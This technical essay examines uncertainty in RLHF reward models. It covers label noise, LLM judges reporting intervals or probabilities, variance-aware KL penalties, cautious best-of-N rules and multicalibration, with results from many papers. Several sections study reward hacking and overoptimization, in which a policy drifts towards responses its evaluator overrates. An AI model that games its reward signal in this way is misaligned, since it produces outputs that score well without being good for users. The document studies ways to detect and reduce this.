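Suppose that people chose the first of two responses 60% of the time. At least three situations would produce this split:

- **A small gap in quality.** The first response is better by 0.4 reward points, and everyone is almost indifferent.
- **Divided people.** Six in ten always choose the first response, and the other four always choose the second.
- **A noisy labeller.** The first response is better by 1.1 points on average, but the labeller's impression of it varies from one reading to the next with a standard deviation of 4.

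If each label comes from a different person, collecting more labels only makes the 60% estimate more precise. Bradley-Terry data on this pair can't show whether the 60% reflects a small reward gap or disagreement between people. The distinction matters because choosing the wrong response does little harm if the gap is small, but if people disagree, there may be no single true reward.

Asking the same people again would identify the divided group, because they would always repeat their choices, while people in the other two situations would repeat them only 52% of the time. A third response can help distinguish a small gap from a noisy labeller. Suppose it is 3 points worse than the second response, and the labeller reads the second and third responses without noise. The labeller will then prefer the first response to the third 97% of the time if the gap is small, but only 83% of the time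 if the labeller is noisy. This calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry curve is right.

Preference datasets seldom contain such comparisons. The 50,000 pairs that Banerjee and Gopalan used have one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. A network trained on data like this has to infer the σ of one response from similar responses to other prompts, and the estimate depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

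*RewardUQ* and PURM make different assumptions about where the randomness in labels comes from. *RewardUQ* treats the reward as fixed and attributes all the randomness to the Bradley-Terry choice, while PURM attributes some of it to the reward.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) focuses on disagreement among annotators. Its reward model outputs a distribution of values for each response. This distribution is meant to reflect *hidden context*, which is anything that affected the annotators' choices but that the model can't see, such as who the annotator was. The paper leaves open when the method recovers the true distribution.

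### Asking a judge

Repeating a judgement measures only the noise that changes from one repeat to the next, which made up about a third of the error variance in Sunkavalli's essay marks. Three repeats estimate even this noise only roughly, with a standard error of about half the true value.

A judge can instead report its uncertainty in a single call. Banerjee and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rate how aesthetically pleasing a text was by giving a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$ between 1 and 100. They treated the score as equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, which gives a variance of $(b-a)^2/12$. For an interval from 40 to 70, the standard deviation is 8.7 points.

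Banerjee and colleagues prompted the judge to represent a diverse population and to widen its interval if people were likely to disagree. The interval's width is therefore a guess about human disagreement, and a judge could give a narrow interval that is far from the true reward. Their experiments can't show whether wide intervals go with large errors, because they took the midpoint as the true reward.

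For comparisons, the judge can state the probability that one response is better. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared several ways to get such a probability from two small open models. The target for each of 1,000 test pairs was the share of ten votes for one of the responses. The typical error below is the root mean square difference from that share. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the choice was right. Both are in percentage points:

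| Source of the probability | Gemma 2 9B: typical error | Gemma 2 9B: calibration error | Qwen 2.5 7B: typical error | Qwen 2.5 7B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated at once | 35 | 11.8 | 43 | 18.5 |
| Stated after reasoning | 33 | 8.7 | 40 | 16.9 |
| Share of 10 repeated verdicts | 35 | 14.0 | 44 | 21.7 |
| Share of 30 repeated verdicts | 35 | 13.7 | 43 | 20.8 |
| Model's internal probability of each verdict | 34 | 12.9 | 42 | 21.0 |
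| Internal probability, rescaled | 29 | 8.3 | 34 | 15.3 |
| Stated, after reinforcement learning | 28 | 8.8 | 30 | 10.2 |

Tripling the number of repeated verdicts made almost no difference, and one call with reasoning did better than thirty repeats. More repeats give a better estimate of how often this judge would choose each response, which isn't the same as how often other raters would choose it.

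The rescaling uses a single number, fitted on separate data, to make all the probabilities less extreme. (Later work fits corrections group by group.) It can't change which response is more likely to be better. The reinforcement learning method does change the judge. If $y$ is 1 when the rater chose the second response and 0 otherwise, a judge that states probability $p$ gets a reward of

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

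When 60% of raters choose the second response, stating a probability of 60% scores 0.76 on average, and stating 100% scores 0.60. Stating the actual share of raters therefore gives the highest average score, even if each training pair has only one label. Li and colleagues got better results from 50,000 pairs with one label each than from training directly on the vote shares of 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, although the training methods also differed.

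The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the results measure how well the judges predicted another model's simulated disagreement. Predicting real people's disagreement may be harder. Even a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split would not establish which of the three explanations for the split applies.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares four estimation methods on the same data. The first puts 20 small networks on top of a frozen base model, and the second trains eight LoRA adapters. The third applies 20 random dropout patterns to a fine-tuned language model and computes the reward from how much more probable fine-tuning made a response. The fourth applies the Laplace approximation to a single output layer.

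Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty $u$, which together define an interval. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

$$\text{ranking score} = \frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}$$

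For example, suppose an evaluator gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, 500 of them confidently, and is confident on 40 of its 200 mistakes. Its ranking score is 500/840 − 40/360, or 0.48. *RewardUQ* also measures the calibration error of the predicted preferences and checks whether the actual preference rates fall outside the predicted limits. Very wide limits would pass that check but give a low ranking score, because hardly any prediction would be confident.

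The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets.

The base model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the base model frozen did much better with a Skywork reward model, already trained on about 26 million comparisons, than with an ordinary Qwen3 language model. Larger models also did better, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors mostly below 10 percentage points.

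Some of this advantage comes from better accuracy, since the ranking score rises when an evaluator gets more pairs right. A better starting model doesn't necessarily produce better noise estimates. It can also introduce shared errors, because 20 small networks built on one Skywork model all depend on what that model learned.

The estimates are not directly comparable in size either. The intervals used $u$ multiplied by 2 for the small networks and dropout, but by 0.5 for the Laplace approximation. A developer who wants a σ in reward points must find the right multiplier from labelled data.

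### Do the estimates predict real errors?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models indicates where the ensemble is wrong. The members had different starting weights in the final layer and were trained on different random samples of the data. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its members' disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

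Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) later had more success with output layers on a shared base. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, they trained a model to check each step of mathematical solutions, labelling only solutions where the output layers disagreed about a step or their average confidence was below 95%. With half the labels, the model matched one trained on all of them. Using both signals worked better than using either alone, and the benefit of more output layers levelled off at about 32. The best threshold for disagreement was a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so layers on a shared base may differ very little even when their disagreement is informative.

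These experiments don't show what happens on unfamiliar inputs, where noise estimates would be most useful. Sun and colleagues measured PURM's uncertainty on ordinary chat and on five unfamiliar datasets (two in mathematics, one legal, one Chinese and one Japanese). Its uncertainty was higher on all five than on chat, while an ensemble of five separately trained reward models gave about the same uncertainty everywhere.

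But they compared average uncertainty and didn't check whether PURM made more errors on those datasets. It may not have made more in mathematics, since it was 96% accurate on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. The overlap measure also rises whenever scores bunch together, so the higher figures for Chinese and Japanese could reflect compressed scores, which are a separate problem from noise.

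The same doubt applies to another test, in which Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should. When half are reversed, there is no consistent preference to learn, so the average rewards move closer together and the overlap grows even if σ stays the same.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives some evidence about unfamiliar subjects, though it comes from language models answering questions, not reward models. The Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions and on slightly different ones. On exam questions from four more distant subjects, a method that learned a distribution over weights during training did better in computer science, law and health, while Laplace did better only in engineering. Estimates tuned on familiar data may therefore become less reliable as the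 inputs change.

There is even less evidence from other languages. Zhou and colleagues found that URM's uncertainty was higher in the languages where its scores were inflated, which suggests that its σ is sensitive to language. But inflated scores are a form of bias, and none of these studies tests whether errors are also more scattered in languages with a higher σ.

To run such a test, a developer could collect careful human marks on the evaluator's scale for each language, subtract the average error to remove the bias, and divide the square of each remaining error by the estimated σ². If the estimates are right and the human marks are accurate, the results should average about 1 in every language. If the evaluator reports a σ of 0.5 in both English and Swahili, but its errors in Swahili have a standard deviation of 2, the Swahili average will be about 16. With 200 marked responses per language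 and bell-shaped errors, the average has a standard error of about 10% of its true value, so the test would also detect much smaller mistakes in σ.

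## Does making the policy avoid uncertain scores help?

Discounting uncertain scores makes selection or training less likely to do harm. Whether it also improves the average result depends on how well the developer can estimate σ and whether the good responses are among those with noisy scores.

### Four cautious rules

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Five scores | Average | σ | Average minus σ | Lowest score |
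|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

A has the higher average, but only because one model gave it a 9. B scores higher if we subtract a multiple of σ from each average, or if we use each answer's lowest score. These two rules are similar because, if the models' scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is typically about 1.16σ below the average. A third rule discards A because its σ is too large. A fourth keeps A's score but penalises the policy more for making A more likely.

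The size of the penalty need not be arbitrary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes an evaluator that returns a whole distribution of possible rewards, and derives from it a single cautious reward to use in training. One way to do this is to assume the worst distribution that is not too far, in KL divergence, from the evaluator's own. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$, this gives

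$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means more caution. If $\eta$ equals the KL weight β, the penalty exactly cancels the drift towards noisy regions calculated earlier. In that example, with β = 0.5, the region with σ = 1 grew from 50% to 82% of responses. Subtracting 1 from its scores and 0.25 from those in the region with σ = 0.5 brings it back to 50%. The policy would still favour the overrated responses within each region.

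### Charging more for drift where σ is large

Banerjee and colleagues use the fourth rule. They multiply the KL penalty by the variance of each score, so the policy maximizes the average of

$$s(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

They illustrate the idea with three options that a policy starts out choosing equally often. The worst option has a very noisy score and the other two have fairly accurate ones. In 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of ending up worse than it started. For a policy that took account of the noise, the chance was 0.15%. (That can't be a direct count out of 1,000, so it probably comes from a fitted curve.)

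They also prove that this kind of caution never increases the chance of a loss. The theorem covers a simpler problem, with a limit on squared distance instead of KL divergence. There, an ordinary policy shifts probability in proportion to the scores, and a variance-aware policy shifts it in proportion to the scores divided by σ². If the errors are independent and Gaussian, with known σ, the chances of a loss are

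$$\text{ordinary: } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum r^{*2}}{\sqrt{\sum \sigma^2 r^{*2}}}\right) \qquad \text{variance-aware: } \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\sum \frac{r^{*2}}{\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here the sums run over all responses, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The second formula never gives a larger chance than the first. The proof doesn't constrain the new probabilities to add up to one. Adding that constraint changes both formulas, but the inequality still holds for small shifts.

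The theorem doesn't cover the size of the average gain, which can be much smaller for the variance-aware policy. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 1 and 1, and noise of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. When each policy's probabilities must add up to one, both policies have a 2.3% chance of a loss. But if both move the same small distance from the starting policy, the variance-aware policy gains less than half as much on average. Because it gives heavy weight to small differences between low-noise scores, it mostly shifts probability between the second and third responses, which are equally good.

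Banerjee and colleagues also give a formula for the best policy under the KL version of their penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s/(\beta\sigma^2)}$$

This is right only if σ is the same for every response to a prompt. Their proof divides by σ² inside an average over responses, which changes the problem when σ varies. The exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s - \mu_x}{\beta\sigma^2} - 1\right)$$

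where $\mu_x$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since σ² divides this constant too, it doesn't cancel out.

The error matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Take two equally likely responses with the same score, one with σ² = 1 and the other with σ² = 4, and let β = 1. If both score 4, the published formula gives the quieter response 95% of the probability. If both score −4, it gives the quieter response only 5%. The exact solution gives it 74% in both cases. It is more than 50% because moving probability from the noisy response to the quiet one makes the weighted penalty negative. (Training code that treats the penalty as part of the reward would drop the −1 and stay at 50%, but σ² would still divide the constant.)

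### Eighty policies per method

To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-aware one, for each of seven combinations of language model and evaluator. The last two columns show the share of policies that did worse than the reference model:

| Model and evaluator | Average reward, ordinary | Average reward, variance-aware | Variance across policies, ordinary | Variance across policies, variance-aware | Worse than reference, ordinary | Worse than reference, variance-aware |
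|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.012 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 | 29.25 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 | 28.36 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 | 32.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 39% | 16% |
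| Qwen2.5 0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |

The variance-aware policies were more consistent but no better on average. None of the seven differences in average reward was statistically significant. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven differences in risk were significant, but only four are significant under a standard test on 80 policies per method. The drops from 48% to 41% and from 29% to 24% could easily be due to chance.

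The GPT-2 result is the most informative because a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. If the results were bell-shaped, the reference model must have scored about 0.16. On that assumption, both methods improved on it by about the same amount, and the variance-aware policies fell below it less often because their results varied less.

The other six combinations used judges that gave an interval for each response. During training, the reward was a random number from that interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. All the noise was therefore redrawn with each reward, and by definition no response was consistently overrated. These runs can show that the method makes training less erratic, but not that it keeps a policy away from responses that the judge overrates. The figures also imply a tiny average improvement over the reference model, less than a quarter of a point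 on a scale from 1 to 100.

A stronger penalty overall may explain some of the consistency. In the runs with judges, both methods started with the same KL weight, and the variance-aware method multiplied it by σ², which is 75 for an interval 30 points wide. An automatic adjustment towards a target KL divergence may have corrected this during training. (The GPT-2 runs avoided the problem by using a quarter of the weight, to match an average variance of about 4.)

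The same doubt applies to a follow-up test in which Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the judge's scale. The ordinary policies' variance was 4.5 times that of the variance-aware policies when scores ran from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times when they ran from 1 to 10. They attribute the smaller ratio to σ becoming more even across responses, but σ² was also smaller everywhere, which weakened the penalty.

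### Subtracting σ or discarding the noisiest options

When choosing among options, there is a theoretical reason to discard very noisy ones instead of lowering their scores. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study a chooser who sees one noisy estimate for each of $n$ options. The true rewards are nonnegative and drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The errors are Gaussian, and the chooser knows the standard deviation σ of each. One intended use is choosing advertisements, where a model's click predictions are noisier for groups of people with less data.

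Picking the option with the highest estimated reward can be almost worthless even if few options are noisy. In the paper's first construction, about $6\ln n$ options have huge noise and the rest have none. One of the noisy options almost always has the highest estimate, and its true reward is at most about four times that of a random pick. Picking the highest estimate among only the noiseless options would achieve at least half of the best possible reward. If one option in $n$ is worth $n$ on average and the others are worth nothing, the gap between the two methods grows in proportion to $n$.

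Subtracting $c\sigma$ can also fail, whatever the value of $c$. The second construction has one option with an exact score, a few with slightly noisy scores and many with very noisy scores. If $c$ is small, a very noisy option still has the highest score after the subtraction. A $c$ large enough to prevent this also rules out the slightly noisy options, leaving only the exact one, whose reward is no better than that of a random pick.

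An invented example with 100 options shows the problem. Each option has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. One estimate is exact, 20 have σ = 4 and 79 have σ = 1,000:

| Rule | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 1.0 |
| Highest estimate | 1.0 |
| Highest estimate minus $c\sigma$, with the best $c$ (about 2.8) | 4.9 |
| Highest estimate after discarding the 79 noisiest | 7.8 |

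The proof for subtraction needs far more extreme numbers, because it uses $n^{1/5626}$ slightly noisy options, a count that reaches two only when $n$ has nearly 1,700 digits. Even then, for the well-behaved reward distributions that the theorem covers, the loss grows only logarithmically in $n$. So the result isn't a reason to expect severe losses from subtracting $c\sigma$ in best-of-64, where noise levels probably differ by a factor of a few, not hundreds.

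It's unclear how many options to discard, since the chooser doesn't know how large the real differences in reward are. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues keep a random fraction of the options, starting with the least noisy, and choose the one with the highest estimate. If a share $q$ of the options has low enough noise, this achieves at least $q^2/20$ of the best possible reward on average. For $q$ = 50% the guarantee is only 1.25%, but it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. A developer with some labelled data could choose a better fraction by trying several.

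The rule needs only the order of the noise levels, not their sizes. This suits methods such as dropout, which rank noise levels more accurately than they estimate their sizes. The shrinkage formula described earlier also handles very noisy options, but it needs both the actual σ and the spread of true rewards. If nearly all the options are very noisy, no rule can do much better than picking at random.

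### Tests with reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested cautious ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

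Best-of-N was tested with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The gold reward eventually fell when responses were chosen by the reward models' average score, but not with either cautious rule. All three rules still ended with a gold reward up to about 75% higher than the average result for a single reward model. With clean training labels, the gain was up to about 30% and the gold reward didn't fall under any of the three rules, so some of the benefit came from averaging rather than caution.

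In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited how much the policy improved.

They also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the policy's responses. The variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the average score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This gives better evidence than the studies in the earlier section on fixed errors that the policy drifts towards uncertain responses, although disagreement isn't the same as error. The experiments are old and the policy had only 1.4 billion parameters. Lowering scores where the models disagree also gives little protection against errors they all share.

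Recent work looks for cheaper signals of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts unusual responses less accurately, and its error serves as the penalty. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model trained on the OpenAssistant dataset scored them. The small network saw only answers to school mathematics questions in training. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

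| Test | Score only | Penalty only | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two less familiar tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model must have been making the choices worse there, and subtracting a penalty from its scores only partly offset this. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because typical answers also tend to have the right format. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required final line, while the cautious choice was short, correct and properly formatted.

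The method also helps only when relying on uncertain scores makes results worse. It would have had less room to help in Gui and colleagues' mathematics tests, where accuracy showed no clear fall as N grew.

Another approach limits how far selection as a whole can move from the original model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can be suboptimal and proposes an optimal algorithm of this type. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this algorithm is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. According to that paper, the algorithm's performance didn't fall as N grew, but it seldom beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

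*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses the simpler rule of choosing the response with the highest lower confidence limit, and proves a bound on how much worse that response is than the best one.

### When the estimate of σ is too low

Caution can fail if the estimate of σ is wrong, because a wide search tends to find the options whose noise the developer has underestimated. Arbital's entry on Goodhart's curse adds that the search will find options where the score has a low σ but measures the wrong target. For example, a reward model may consistently score longer answers higher. More data would lower σ without removing this bias.

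Suppose that all responses are equally good. For 89% of them the evaluator's noise is 0.5, and for the other 11% it is 3. The developer knows about most of the noisy responses, but believes that one in eleven of them (1% of all responses) has noise of 0.5. Here is how often best-of-N chooses a noisy response:

| Rule | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Highest score minus 3 × estimated σ | about 20% | about 95% |

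The penalty prevents most of the bad choices at N = 64 but makes hardly any difference at N = 1,000, where the misjudged 1% win almost every time. Caution is therefore more useful when optimization is also limited, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that the cautious rules worked best with a small KL penalty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards where models or annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that the average error is limited by a quantity that rises with the estimated uncertainty. This assumption rules out large errors where uncertainty is low, which are the ones a strong optimizer would find.

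*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses a *conformal* method, which sets the width of each interval from errors on held-out data, and builds the result into GRPO. Conformal guarantees normally apply on average to inputs like the held-out ones, so they can fail in a small region or once training has changed the policy's responses. Relabelling some of the new responses and refitting σ during training would help with both problems.

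### Languages and subjects with little data

Estimates of σ could be raised until they were almost never too low, but Arbital's entry warns that so much caution might prevent any action at all. In practice, the cost would fall mainly on languages and subjects where the evaluator has little data. Its size depends on which rule the developer uses. Suppose the evaluator is equally noisy on every response to a Swahili prompt:

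| Rule | Effect on Swahili prompts |
|---|---|
| Subtract a multiple of σ | None, since every response loses the same amount |
| Use the lowest score in the ensemble | None on average |
| Discard uncertain samples | Little or no training |
| Multiply the KL penalty by σ² | The policy stays close to the reference model |

(Subtracting σ does affect Swahili if developers pool responses to many prompts and keep only the highest-scoring ones for training.)

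Scaling the KL penalty with σ², the variance of the score noise, can severely limit learning where scores are noisy. Suppose a policy starts with 20% right answers in both English and Swahili, and right answers score one point more than wrong ones on average. The noise is redrawn at each judgement, with σ equal to 0.5 in English and 2 in Swahili. With an ordinary KL weight of 0.25, accuracy would eventually reach 93% in both languages. If the developer makes the weight proportional to σ² and keeps it at 0.25 for English, the Swahili weight becomes 4. Accuracy would still reach 93% in English, but only 24% in Swahili.

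The case for caution is stronger if the evaluator's errors are fixed, meaning that they recur when it judges the same answer again. Some of the apparent improvement in Swahili would then come from answers that the evaluator overrates, so holding the policy back would lose less real quality. But multiplying by σ² is a crude way to hold it back. In this example, it makes the Swahili signal 16 times weaker than the English one, whereas the shrinkage formula would make it only four times weaker if true rewards had a standard deviation of 1. Before choosing a rule, a developer should find out how much of the noise is fixed, for example by comparing repeated judgements with careful human marks.

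Buying more labels reduces the noise itself. In the earlier Laplace example, 100 Swahili comparisons left an uncertainty of 0.1. This kind of uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so 300 more would halve it to 0.05. Adding 300 comparisons to the 10,000 English ones would reduce the uncertainty there by only about 1.5%. At five minutes each, the 300 Swahili comparisons would take a Swahili speaker 25 hours.

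More labels reduce uncertainty caused by a lack of data, but not the random variation in a judge's scores from one call to the next. They may also not help if the underlying language model represents Swahili badly. Adding labels has diminishing returns as well. If Aouad and colleagues' rule holds within a single language, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would raise the largest possible gain from training by only about 15%.

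Developers can both collect more labels and make the policy cautious. When Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data, cautious ensembles improved on a single reward model, and this gain added to the gain from extra data. They didn't test individual languages or subjects, so it's unclear how to split a fixed budget between labels and caution where data is scarce. For a language with only 100 comparisons, spending on labels first seems better, because they can improve a poor evaluator and caution can only limit the damage it does.

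## What do multiaccuracy and multicalibration guarantee?

Developers can also use human labels to correct an evaluator's scores. With enough labels for Swahili responses, a developer can find the average human score of the responses that the evaluator scored 0.7, and replace 0.7 with that average. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are two standards for how thorough such a correction has to be. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed multicalibration as a fairness condition for cases such as a lender who gives every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan, including those who would certainly repay.

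### The definitions

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, so that $s$ is a predicted probability that a response is good and $r^*$ is the true probability. A *group* is a set of prompt-response pairs, and groups may overlap, as Swahili responses and long responses do. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 inside a group and 0 outside it. An evaluator is *multiaccurate* over a collection of groups, with error at most α, if for every group in the collection

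$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g\,(s - r^*)\,]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

It is *multicalibrated* if the same holds when the errors at each score level $v$ count separately and can't cancel:

$$\sum_v \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g\,\mathbb{1}\{s=v\}\,(s - r^*)\,]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

Ordinary calibration is multicalibration with a single group that contains everything. Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly, but good-or-bad labels average to it, so a developer can check both multiaccuracy and multicalibration with labelled responses.

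These formulas allow larger average errors for small groups. If Swahili makes up 2% of the data and α is 0.01, the average Swahili score can be wrong by 0.5. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error relative to group size, but small groups then need more data.

Here are three invented evaluators. Each row is a quarter of the data, and the only groups are the two languages:

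| Responses | Share that are good | Language-blind | Reversed in Swahili | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, long | 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| English, short | 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Swahili, long | 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Swahili, short | 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The language-blind evaluator is calibrated overall, because 70% of the responses scoring 0.7 are good and 30% of those scoring 0.3 are. But among the responses scoring 0.7, 90% of those in English are good, compared with 50% of those in Swahili.

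The reversed evaluator is multiaccurate because its average scores, 0.7 in English and 0.3 in Swahili, match the fraction of responses that are good in each language. It isn't multicalibrated, because Swahili responses that score 0.5 are good 10% of the time, while those that score 0.1 are good 50% of the time. Best-of-N would therefore pick the Swahili responses that are less likely to be good.

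The flat evaluator is multicalibrated over the two languages but useless for choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Adding long responses as a third group would show that it is miscalibrated on them, because 90% of the long responses it scores 0.7 are good, rather than 70%.

Multiaccuracy doesn't rule out noise that averages to zero within each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group in which everyone's true probability is one half, and a predictor that gives an arbitrary half of them 1 and the rest 0. The average is right, so the predictor is multiaccurate. Multicalibration rules it out because the people given a 1 have an average true probability of one half, not 1.

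### Finding leftover error and correcting it

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose for multicalibration works like this:

1. Start by giving every response a score of 0.5, or start from the scores of an existing evaluator.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bins.
3. Take one group and one bin, and compare the average score of the responses in both with their average label. Skip combinations that contain too few responses.
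4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to the score of every response in that combination, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no combination has a gap above the tolerance.
6. Give all the responses in a bin the bin's average score.

For multiaccuracy, the algorithm compares whole groups and needs no bins.

Applied to the language-blind evaluator, it would find that English responses scoring 0.7 are good 90% of the time and raise them to 0.9. It would then raise the other English responses from 0.3 to 0.5, and lower the Swahili ones from 0.7 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.1. After these four corrections every score is right. (That is only because each combination of language and score happens to be a single row of the table.)

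When groups overlap, a correction to long responses can spoil an earlier correction to Swahili ones. The algorithm still can't go round in circles, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true rewards overall. If a combination contains a share $w$ of the data and has a gap of $\delta$, correcting it changes the mean squared error by

$$w\,(\delta^2 - 2\delta \cdot \delta) = -w\,\delta^2$$

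In the example, each correction lowers the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so four corrections take it from 0.04 to zero. If every score starts at 0.5, the initial mean squared error is at most 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05 and combinations that each contain at least 0.1% of the data, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.0000025, so there can be at most 100,000 corrections.

The same argument shows that correcting an evaluator makes it at most slightly less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that its mean squared error rises by less than 6α, and that if the scores change a lot, they become more accurate.

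Each correction changes which responses fall in which bin, so with a finite set of labels, the algorithm chooses its later comparisons using labels it has already used. Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops overstated their gains for the same reason. Collecting fresh labels for every correction would be expensive, so the algorithm instead submits its current average and receives the labels' average, with random noise added, only if the two are far apart. This limits how closely the corrections can fit the quirks of the sample.

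### What it costs

Until recently nobody knew how many labels multicalibration requires. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results to a common measure of error, ε. The original algorithm needed a number of labels proportional to about $\varepsilon^{-7}$, and the best later ones needed about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The paper proves that no method can do better than $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in general. *Calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy over the groups with calibration over the data as a whole, is cheaper, as Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the rates are:

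| Guarantee | Labels needed | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |
| Multiaccuracy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, with some randomness in the scores | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, with fixed scores | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |

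The number of groups matters much less. It affects the amount of data needed mainly through its logarithm, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles that part of the requirement.

If the number of groups is small and fixed, multicalibration needs only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ labeled responses. The developer sorts the data into cells by group membership and scores each response with the average label in its cell. Ten languages make ten cells, but ten overlapping traits can make 1,024, one for each combination. This method produces the flat evaluator from the table, which needs fewer labels because it doesn't distinguish between responses in the same cell.

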